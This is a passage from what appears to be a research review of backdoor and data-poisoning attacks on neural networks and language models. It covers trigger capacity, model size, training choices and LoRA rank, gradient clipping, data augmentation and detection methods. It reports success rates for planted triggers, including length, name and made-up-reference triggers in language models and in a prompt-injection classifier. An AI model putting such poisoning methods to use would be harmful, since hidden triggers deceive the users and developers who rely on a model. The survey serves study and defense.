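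A learner who knows which changes to an input should be harmless can also use adversarial training, which penalizes a classifier if any of these changes alters its answer. Under further assumptions, this either produces a classifier without a backdoor or leaves a high loss that reveals the poisoning. In a test on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. Spare capacity makes an attack possible, but its success also depends on what the learner requires of the model beyond fitting the training data.

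### What gradient descent finds

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, not by searching a set of classifiers for one with no errors. Arpit and colleagues distinguish a network's representational capacity (the functions it could compute with some setting of its parameters) from its effective capacity (the functions a particular training procedure can reach on some dataset). Memorization capacity is representational, so it does not indicate whether gradient descent finds the backdoor or how long that takes.

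In theory, this gap hardly matters when there are enough poisoned examples, because nearly any classifier that fits the data will have the backdoor. But real attacks use few poisoned examples, and a large network could instead memorize each one separately. Explaining why training usually finds the backdoor therefore still requires something like simplicity bias.

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) shows that two learners can differ in how vulnerable they are to a backdoor even when both have room for a trigger. It compares two kernel methods, which predict a label by comparing a new input with the training examples. The artificial data has three dimensions: one for variety among examples, one that separates the classes and one reserved for the trigger. The backdoor succeeded with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide neural network. With the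 Laplace kernel, which gives more influence to nearby examples, the backdoor changed the prediction for only one of the triggered test points. The paper conjectures that neural networks are vulnerable because training examples far from an input have an unusually large influence on the prediction.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* analyzes a single neuron and finds that how strong a rare trigger must be depends on whether training is lazy or involves feature learning.

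### Model size

If a lack of spare capacity were the usual limit on backdoors, small models should resist them and large ones should be easy targets. In recent experiments on language models, larger models were somewhat easier to backdoor, but there was no clear size below which backdoors failed.

The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, not a word or phrase. Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters all learned it. Such a trigger is hard to describe as a region without real data, since ordinary text comes in many lengths. To give the attacker's answer to long inputs, a model must change its behavior on some inputs that real users might send.

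*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) compares models of different sizes that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The average success rate of three attacks rose from 78.63% at 500 million parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. The paper attributes the rise to larger models' greater capacity to memorize backdoor patterns. But the larger models also wrote correct code more often, so they may simply have learned everything better, including the backdoor.

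*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found a smaller increase in attack success rate, from 85.7% for TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to 89.47% for LLaMA2, with 7 billion. Clean accuracy was lower in the larger model, at 84.2% compared with 98.7%. The paper suggests that backdoors interfere more with normal behavior in larger models. Spare capacity should have the opposite effect, because a model with more room can keep the backdoor and normal behavior further apart. The comparison covers only two models, from different developers, so the gap may have little to do with size.

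*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests how little capacity an attack needs. It reports many experiments that shared the same training runs, with models of different sizes trained from scratch. An attack that makes a model reveal its prompt still worked in a model with 179 million parameters, while the ability to solve mathematical problems appeared only in models with at least 546 million. In general, the planted material had more effect on larger models.

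*SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers for image classifiers, also reports that models with a large capacity and many weights are more vulnerable, and that success rates differ drastically between models.

The best evidence that limited capacity can prevent a backdoor comes from *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), which tested relatively simple classifiers as well as neural networks. Reducing a model's complexity could make the backdoor fail while clean accuracy stayed high. The range of complexity where this worked shrank when the attacker used more poisoned examples or a larger, more visible trigger. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, a limit on the weights that excludes a weak trigger may still allow a strong one.

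More width can also reduce the harm that odd examples do to normal performance. When Arpit and colleagues replaced some handwritten digits in a training set with noise, the networks that did best on clean digits were wider than those that did best without noise. They suggest that a wider network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data. They found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

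### How many triggers a network can hold

Manoj and Blum also prove that a memorization capacity of at least $k$ allows $k$ simultaneous backdoors, each with its own trigger and target label. The number of poisoned examples required for each backdoor grows only slightly, because $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(k/\delta)$.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The triggers were the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", with 150 poisoned examples for each. All three worked about as well together as when the researchers trained a separate model for each. In the LLaMA model, the success rate for "James Bond" was 89.45% alone and 88.21% with the other two. A name that had not been a trigger in training changed the answer in about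 20% of cases, which was the models' normal error rate.

The three triggers may share capacity, because they all led to the same target label and a model could treat them as variants of one rule. A further experiment suggests that models do this when triggers are similar. When "James Bond" was the only trigger used in training, "James" by itself succeeded 42.73% of the time. This rose to 70.90% when the researchers added two more triggers that the model represented in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar". Testing capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense would require giving different triggers different target labels and adding more triggers until the attack or clean accuracy suffered.

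Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, went much further, though with single inputs instead of general rules. A fingerprint is a secret key and response that let a model's owner recognize copies of the model. The researchers used keys of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and responses of one token. They added 24,576 of these pairs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant loss in general ability. A 1-billion-parameter model held 8,192 pairs with little loss, and it still gave the correct response to close to half of the keys after further training on other data.

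These fingerprints are memorized exceptions, so the figures do not give the number of backdoors a model can hold. But the effect of adding them on the model's performance depended on how close the keys were to normal text. Memorizing keys that were random strings of tokens did not affect performance on useful tasks, whereas with ordinary English sentences as keys and random responses, performance fell significantly beyond 256 pairs. Nasery and colleagues avoided most of this loss by choosing responses that were plausible but unlikely under the original model. Real users almost never send random strings, and the model could learn arbitrary answers to them with almost no loss of performance, much as Manoj and Blum's theory would suggest.

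## Training choices that speed or slow the learning of a trigger, from 2021

A network with spare capacity can fit the same training data in many ways. Developers influence which one training finds through ordinary decisions, such as how long to train, how strongly to penalize large weights and whether to alter the images. Changing any of these can also test what causes backdoors. If a change weakens the network's response to the trigger more than its performance on the normal task, the backdoor probably depended on whatever the change removed.

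### Backdoor learning curves

*Backdoor Learning Curves* measures how readily a model learns a backdoor by gradually giving the poisoned examples more weight in training. The model minimizes

$$L(D, w) + \beta L(P, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

Here $D$ is the clean data, $P$ the poisoned examples and $w$ the model's parameters. The term $\Omega(w)$ penalizes large weights, which is known as regularization, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned examples have no influence, and at $\beta = 1$ each one counts as much as a clean example. The learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, changes as $\beta$ rises. Its slope at the start, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is

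$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\Big|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

A value near 1 means the model learns the backdoor as soon as the poisoned examples have any influence, and a value near 0 means it hardly responds to them.

Most of the experiments trained linear classifiers and kernel classifiers, which can have curved decision boundaries, to separate two classes, such as airplanes and frogs. The backdoor learning curves fell faster with weaker regularization, more poisoned examples, or a larger or more visible trigger. As long as the classifier was flexible enough, the loss on clean test images hardly changed.

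A simplified calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose the trigger has to add 1 to a model's score to produce the attacker's label. It has strength $v$, appears in a share $p$ of the training examples, and the model multiplies it by a weight $w$. If training minimizes $\beta p(1 - vw)^2 + \lambda w^2$, the model's response to the trigger is

$$vw = \frac{\beta p v^2}{\beta p v^2 + \lambda}$$

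With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a feature of strength 1 that appears in every example reaches 95% of the required response, while a trigger of the same strength in 1% of the examples reaches only 17%. A penalty that barely affects common features can therefore suppress a rare one. An attacker can compensate by doubling the trigger's strength, which raises the response to 44%, or by poisoning 10% of the examples, which raises it to 67%.

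This may explain the settings in which the paper found high clean accuracy but no working backdoor. For kernel classifiers, these settings combined strong regularization with a smooth decision boundary. Two other measurements fit the calculation. The weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor, and regularization discourages such growth. Many of the training images that most influenced a prediction contained the trigger in the more complex classifiers, but not in the simpler ones.

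The evidence from deep networks is more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned pre-trained networks with 18 and 50 layers on photographs of ten classes, using a patterned trigger that covers the whole image. The results were as follows:

| Layers | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
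| 18 | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| 18 | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 10 | 72.0% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, using the smaller network and training it for less time halved the success rate and lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. At 15%, the same choices made little difference. The slope was much less informative for these networks. When the researchers estimated it with a very small weight on the poisoned examples, it exceeded 0.995 in all eight cases, even though success rates ranged from 42% to 95%.

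### Limits on fine-tuning

Developers can limit capacity more directly when fine-tuning a language model, because they can choose how much of the model may change. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa, alongside shorter training and smaller training steps. They froze the original model and trained only a set of added parameters. A small network generated all of these parameters from a short list of numbers, and the length of that list, called the bottleneck dimension, limited how much the parameters could vary.

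When the trigger was unusual words in movie reviews, reducing the bottleneck dimension from 32 to 4 lowered the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. The limit had to apply to all the added parameters together. Standard methods that restrict each part of the model separately did not defend well.

Lowering the learning rate also helped, but less reliably. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, a fortyfold reduction lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 60.8% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 91.6%. How much the trigger changed the text also seemed to matter. At a poisoning rate of 10% and the smallest bottleneck, the trigger words succeeded 11.6% of the time, whereas a trigger based on sentence structure, which requires rewriting the whole sentence, succeeded 42.1% of the time.

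Zhu and colleagues then replaced the backdoor with a harmless second task. They mixed 6,920 movie reviews with 464 news articles that the model had to sort by topic. Reducing the bottleneck dimension from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news articles. Lower learning rates and fewer epochs had similar effects. This is strong evidence that these limits hinder the learning of rare patterns in general, as in the calculation above, and not just triggers. A model trained with them may therefore lose rare but legitimate abilities.

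The method carried over only partly to images. Zhu and colleagues found that a network pre-trained on a large photo collection, then trained at a low learning rate, learned most of the normal task before it learned a patch trigger. Stopping training early then weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images and did not work against a pattern blended into the whole image.

More recent research concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large language models cheaply. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

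$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the update. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to poisoning meant to degrade the model's overall performance. To resist backdoors, it recommends small random starting values in the matrix $A$ and the lowest rank that still gives good performance on the task.

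In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested the effect of LoRA rank on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was trained to recognize prompt injections, inputs that try to override a system's instructions. The training set had 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones, which were harmful prompts that contained a made-up reference to a technical standard and were labeled harmless. The attack succeeded 52.8% of the time on average at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs was between 95.4% and 96.6% throughout.

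Lelle's result supports the idea that a backdoor needs some capacity beyond what the task requires, but restricting capacity offers limited protection. At rank 8, which is already low, the attack still worked about half the time. Lelle used the same optimizer and batch size in all these runs, so the study does not show how either affects a backdoor.

Limiting how much a model can change may also protect an existing backdoor. A user who updates only a small part of a model may leave an earlier attacker's backdoor intact, according to *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024). *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports backdoor success rates close to 100% with a variant of LoRA. Adding regularization reduced them to roughly single digits or the low teens, with no unusual loss of clean accuracy.

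### Clipped and noisy gradients

If poisoned examples succeed because they produce unusually large gradients, limiting the size of each gradient should stop them. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested a training method called DP-SGD, which researchers originally developed to protect the privacy of training data. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, it updates the model with

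$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

The first part shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to that length. The second adds random noise, whose strength depends on $\sigma$.

Hong and colleagues tested how a trigger affects gradients by further training a network, already trained on pictures of clothing, on data in which 1% of the images had a white square and the label "coat". At first, the poisoned images produced much larger gradients than the clean ones. This difference shrank during training, and by the end the two kinds of gradient were nearly at right angles. The researchers conclude that the network had learned the square with little disturbance to its existing features, which fits the small effect of backdoors on accuracy on clean images.

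Clipping limits the length of each gradient but does not stop gradients from pointing in the same direction. Suppose 100 clean gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, while five poisoned gradients of length 5 all point the same way. The clean gradients add up to a length of about 10 and the poisoned ones to 25. Clipping every gradient to length 1 reduces the poisoned total to 5, but 25 poisoned examples in the batch would bring it back to 25.

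Hong and colleagues saw this effect in an attack that used no trigger and aimed to change a model's answer on one particular input. Stricter clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. Adding strong noise lowered the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

DP-SGD did badly when other researchers tested it against backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tried it on seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 94% to 71% on average, yet four of the attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tuned its settings for each attack. This lowered the success rates of three dirty-label attacks to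 between 15% and 40%, but clean accuracy was only 44% to 53%.

Noise therefore tends to harm learning of the normal task at least as much as learning of the trigger. This would be expected if triggers are easy to learn because their gradients agree, since gradients that point the same way add up over many steps while random noise averages out. The size of individual gradients seems to matter less.

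### Altered training images

Many training programs alter images at random so that networks do not rely on irrelevant details. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, compared two of these methods, mixup and CutMix. Mixup averages two whole images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another:

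$$\tilde x = M\odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that comes from $x_i$. A square of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. Pasting a square of this size from an airplane picture into a deer picture gives a label that is 25% "airplane" and 75% "deer". When the square includes the trigger, the network trains on the whole trigger with a label that is mostly "deer". In other cases, the pasted square covers the trigger or cuts through it.

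Borgnia and colleagues put a patch of 4 by 4 pixels on images in one class of CIFAR-10, without changing any labels, and trained an 18-layer network. The results, averaged over four runs, were as follows:

| Training | Attack success, all images in the class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
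| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix weakened the trigger without harming the task. Clean accuracy rose by nine percentage points only when every image in the class had the patch. In that case, the ordinary network had relied on the patch and learned the class itself poorly. With 10% of the class patched, clean accuracy rose by one point.

Mixup leaves the whole trigger visible but fainter, and dilutes the label by the same proportion, so Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the network can still associate the patch with the class. The difference between mixup and CutMix suggests that a patch trigger depends on remaining intact, while the evidence for an airplane is spread widely enough to remain when part of the picture is replaced. This agrees with the suspicion in *BackdoorBench* that random cropping slows the learning of small patches. If so, CutMix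 should work less well against triggers that cover the whole image, which the experiment did not include.

Less carefully chosen alterations reduce clean accuracy more. When Gao and colleagues distorted training images at random, the success rate of a patch trigger fell from 100% to 45%, and clean accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. Random pixel noise lowered the success rate of a blended trigger from 98% to 57% and clean accuracy from 95% to 87%.

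### Features learned without labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether a network needs the attacker's labels to form a feature for the trigger. They compared ordinary training with self-supervised learning, in which the network sees no labels and learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. When they plotted the features of poisoned images after ordinary training, these images formed a cluster of their own, in both a dirty-label and a clean-label attack. After self-supervised learning, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their true class.

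Their defense uses this in three stages:

1. Train the network's internal features on all the images without labels.
2. Freeze those features and train only the last layers with the labels. Examples with false labels then tend to have a high loss.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the examples with the lowest loss, remove the others, and fine-tune the whole network on both groups.

On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the success rates of four attacks from at least 98% to below 2%, but clean accuracy fell by two to five percentage points. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the undefended network's. The defense still worked at a poisoning rate of 20%.

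When the researchers then replaced only the first stage with ordinary supervised training, all four attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. With self-supervised features and ordinary training of the last layers, success rates were between 5% and 12%, though clean accuracy was only 80% to 82%. The backdoor's success therefore depended mostly on how the features were learned, and the later stages mainly restored clean accuracy.

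This result favors the shortcut explanation over one based on capacity alone. The network was the same size in both cases, but it formed a separate group for the poisoned images only when the trigger helped it predict a label. However, self-supervised learning also used strong image alterations, which Huang and colleagues think damage the trigger. Supervised training with the same alterations would show how much of the effect comes from removing the labels.

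An attacker who knows about the defense could look for a trigger that stands out even without labels. Huang and colleagues tried this by computing a pattern that could change the whole image and was meant to group poisoned images together. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defense and 1.0% with it. They suggest the pattern worked only for the features of the network used to compute it. They mention but did not test attacks on self-supervised learning itself, so this one failure does not show that the defense would stop other attackers who know about it.

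### Adversarial training

Studies disagree most about adversarial training, which minimizes the loss under the most harmful permitted change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ contains the altered versions of the image $x_i$ considered during training, usually all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit $\epsilon$.

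If adding the trigger is one of the input changes used in adversarial training, the network should learn to ignore it. In Manoj and Blum's handwritten-digit test, ordinary training gave an attack success rate of 100% at every level of poisoning, while adversarial training kept it at 5% or less. The adversarially trained network misclassified between 2% and 6% of clean test digits.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks more robust to adversarial changes were more vulnerable to backdoors. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper offers a narrower interpretation, that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and therefore learn triggers more readily when the trigger and the label agree, as in clean-label attacks.

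Gao and colleagues showed that the effect of adversarial training on a backdoor attack depends on which changes to the images it considers and how large they are. They tested a clean-label patch attack on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. When training limited the change to each pixel, raising that limit, $\epsilon$, first made the attack more successful. At 12/255 of the brightness range, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the success rate was close to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%. When training instead considered small shifts in the positions of pixels, the attack failed almost completely, and clean accuracy was about 85%.

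The opposite was true for a pattern blended into the whole image. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 5%, with a clean accuracy of 87%, while shifting pixels did not work well. In both cases, adversarial changes were more effective than random ones at a similar clean accuracy.

A likely explanation is that adversarial training weakens whichever features the permitted changes can disrupt. Changes limited to 12/255 are too small to erase a high-contrast patch, but they can disrupt many fine details that help identify a picture's content, so the network relies more on the patch. The distortions that Turner and colleagues added to poisoned images strengthened clean-label attacks in a similar way. If this explanation is right, the conflicting studies both support the view that a network learns a trigger more readily when the other available features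 become harder to use.

Gao and colleagues also combined pixel limits with shifts in position. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 97% to 2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy under the patch attack fell from 77% to 56%.

Later papers have not replaced the trade-off with a simple rule. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still describes it as the general observation, but only for certain types of adversarial attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned networks. Adversarial training helped somewhat, but training against larger changes did not always make networks safer, and accuracy fell considerably.

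### Comparison of the choices

The effects of these choices, and how well the evidence supports them, are as follows:

| Choice | Effect on the trigger | Effect on the normal task | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger regularization | Slows rare triggers, but more poisoned examples or a stronger trigger can compensate | Small in a limited range of settings | Good for simple classifiers, limited for deep networks |
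| Small bottleneck in fine-tuning | Large reduction for trigger words, less for changes to whole sentences | Usually one to three points, with greater harm to rare tasks | Good for RoBERTa |
| Lower LoRA rank | Partial reduction at rank 8, none at rank 16 or above with 25 poisoned examples | Almost none in the same test | Moderate, from two recent studies |
| Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate | Often a large reduction, but some triggers persist | Usually small for text, larger for images | Moderate, mostly for pre-trained models |
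| Clipped and noisy gradients | Unreliable, with several attacks still near 100% | Large loss | Good evidence of failure, from two separate tests |
| CutMix | Large reduction for a small patch | None, or a gain | Limited to one network and one type of trigger |
| Self-supervised features before labels | Near-complete prevention in the full defense | Two to five points on CIFAR-10 | Good for the tested attacks, but strong image alterations complicate the cause |
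| Adversarial training | Helps or harms, depending on the trigger and the permitted changes | Often ten points or more on CIFAR-10 | Good evidence that the effect varies |

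## Whether a trigger differs in kind from a natural feature, from 2023

Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images form their own cluster in an ordinarily trained network. Since 2018, many defenses have relied on this kind of separation and treated poisoned examples as outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued instead that a trigger is just another feature of the data. If they are right, a network learns a trigger the same way it learns that whiskers indicate a cat, and backdoors need no separate learning mechanism.

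### Poisoned examples as outliers

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked at all the training images with the same label. If an attacker has added a trigger to some airplanes and relabeled them "bird", the images with that label are a mixture of many real birds and a few altered airplanes. For each image $x_i$, the researchers took its representation $R(x_i)$, the list of numbers that a late layer of the trained network computes, and subtracted the class average $\bar R$. They then found the direction $v$ in which these lists vary most and gave each image the score

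$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A small group far from the rest adds a lot of variation in its own direction, so its members tend to get high scores. Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images, with triggers as small as a single pixel. Removing the images with the highest scores and retraining often eliminated the backdoor. In one case, adding poisoned cars to the cat class moved the average representation, whose length was 89, by only 7.3. But the class's largest singular value, which measures the spread in direction $v$, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

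The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, so training must have amplified the difference. Tran and colleagues argue that training strengthens the network's response to the trigger because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label.

They also proved that the method works if the average representations of clean and poisoned images, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, are far enough apart:

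$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee requires the two groups' averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and more than 24 apart if 1% is. Smaller gaps may also be enough, but the requirement suggests why small groups are harder to find.

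Later attacks removed the separation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures detected no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, because the representations of poisoned and clean images hardly differed. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that many earlier attacks produce separate groups but reports that backdoors can succeed without them. Training on poisoned data therefore commonly produces separation, but a backdoor does not require it, just as it does not require dormant neurons.

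### The argument that triggers are ordinary features

Outlier detection comes from robust statistics, where researchers usually know something about the shape of ordinary data, for instance that it follows a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has such a description of photographs. They argue that without one, it is impossible to tell a trigger from a feature already in the data.

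They support this with an attack on ImageNet, in which they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then leaned toward "cat" when they added a hat to pictures from other classes. But cats in hats are plausible, and someone could have collected such pictures innocently. If an attacker and an honest collector produced identical datasets, no algorithm given only the data could tell the two cases apart.

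Other triggers exist without any change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and in earlier research on CIFAR-10, adding antlers made "deer" more likely. These cases are less convincing than the hats because the picture does contain a tennis ball and antlers are real evidence of a deer, whereas a hat indicates a cat only in the altered dataset.

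Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense must make assumptions, and they identify four kinds:

- Poisoned and clean examples have separate representations, which some attacks avoid.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch. A hat need not fit this description.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label attacks can violate this assumption.
- The features needed for the task appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare, so defenses that rely on this assumption can guarantee protection only against small numbers of poisoned examples.

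Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion formally in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They proved that no method can detect backdoors universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take very few different values. They add that detection can still work in specific settings, as many successful defenses show.

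### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything that is either present or absent in an input. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set includes one more such example.

The output they use is the margin $f(z;S')$. This is the score for the label of example $z$ minus the highest score for any other class, after training on a subset $S'$ of the data. For a poisoned image in a dirty-label attack, the label is the attacker's, so a positive margin means that the backdoor works on that image. If $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ other examples with it are in the training subset, the strength is

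$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose the average margin on poisoned images is −2 after training with 100 other poisoned examples and −1.98 with 101. The trigger's strength at $k=100$ is then 0.02, and if it stayed constant, another 99 examples would bring the average margin to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues expect a rare dog breed to be a strong feature, because a few more pictures of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed. Adding pictures with grass or sky makes much less difference.

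The definition leaves the example $z$ out of the training subset, so the trigger's strength would be close to zero in a network that memorized each poisoned photograph separately.

To measure strength, the researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset. Each half contained about 250 poisoned images, though the number varied by chance. A network's margin on unseen poisoned images rose steadily with the number it had trained on, while its margin on clean images stayed the same. Poisoned examples therefore reinforce one another, which agrees with the unlearning results of Li and colleagues.

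### Whether the trigger is the strongest feature

Measuring the strength of every possible feature in this way is impossible, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximation. For each image $z$, they fitted a linear model that predicts the margin by adding up a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every training image $i$ in the subset. If $\Phi$ is the set of $p$ images with a feature, out of $n$ images in total, the feature's strength is approximately

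$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{z,i}\right)$$

The part in brackets compares the average influence on $z$ of images that share the feature and images that do not. For poisoned images, these estimates agreed well with direct measurements of strength.

The researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four dirty-label and four clean-label, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. For seven of the attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger at each image separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.97. One of the seven was a clean-label attack that succeeded only 16% of the time, so a trigger can noticeably shift a network's scores even when it changes few of its answers.

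Khaddaj and colleagues take these results as evidence that the trigger is usually the strongest feature. The evidence is indirect, because the calculation starts from the known set of poisoned images and does not compare it with every other set of the same size. Their defense is a better test because it searches for groups of images that strongly support one another's labels without knowing which images are poisoned. Its scores identified poisoned images with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained. Success rates had ranged from 16% to 99%, and they fell below 4% for all eight attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The trigger was therefore at least among the strongest features in these datasets.

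The exception was a dirty-label attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, for which the AUC was only 0.61. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference to the margin, so the trigger's strength was essentially zero. The network had most likely already learned the backdoor as well as it could. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, which included about 750 poisoned images, the strength rose and the AUC reached 0.99. The other dirty-label attack at 5% did not have this problem.

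Strength here means the slope of the learning curve, not its height, so a highly effective backdoor can have no strength. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that the margin must rise from a low value without poisoned examples to a high value with all of them. The slope must therefore be steep somewhere in between, but not necessarily at the number of examples where a defender measures it.

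### Natural backdoors

If triggers are ordinary features, some ordinary features should work as triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that nobody had poisoned, with at least one in every model. The researchers searched for patterns of known trigger types that would make a model assign most inputs to a chosen class. They accepted a pattern only if it changed the input no more than the corresponding poisoning attack does.

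Average success rates for some of these types across 20 CIFAR-10 networks were as follows:

| Type of natural trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 86% |
| Wave pattern | 69% |
| Photo filter | 68% |
| Slight warping | 32% |

The first figure is unsurprising, since replacing half of a picture often changes what it shows. But on ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a model assign 94% of 50,000 images to one class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to movie reviews could flip 90% of a model's judgments about whether they were positive or negative.

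These natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. When the researchers computed patterns using three networks, most of the patterns also worked more than 70% of the time on networks with other designs trained on the same dataset. An attacker still has to search for a natural trigger, whereas poisoning the data lets them choose a trigger in advance.

Natural triggers are generally weaker in models that process program code. *Securing Code Understanding* searched for variable and function names that would change a model's answer in 44 scenarios. Success rates for three older models, over different target answers, were as follows:

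| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting defects | 18–57% | 3–10% | 62–74% |
| Summarizing code | 1–10% | 7–22% | 1–5% |
| Repairing code | 2–9% | 1–6% | 1–4% |

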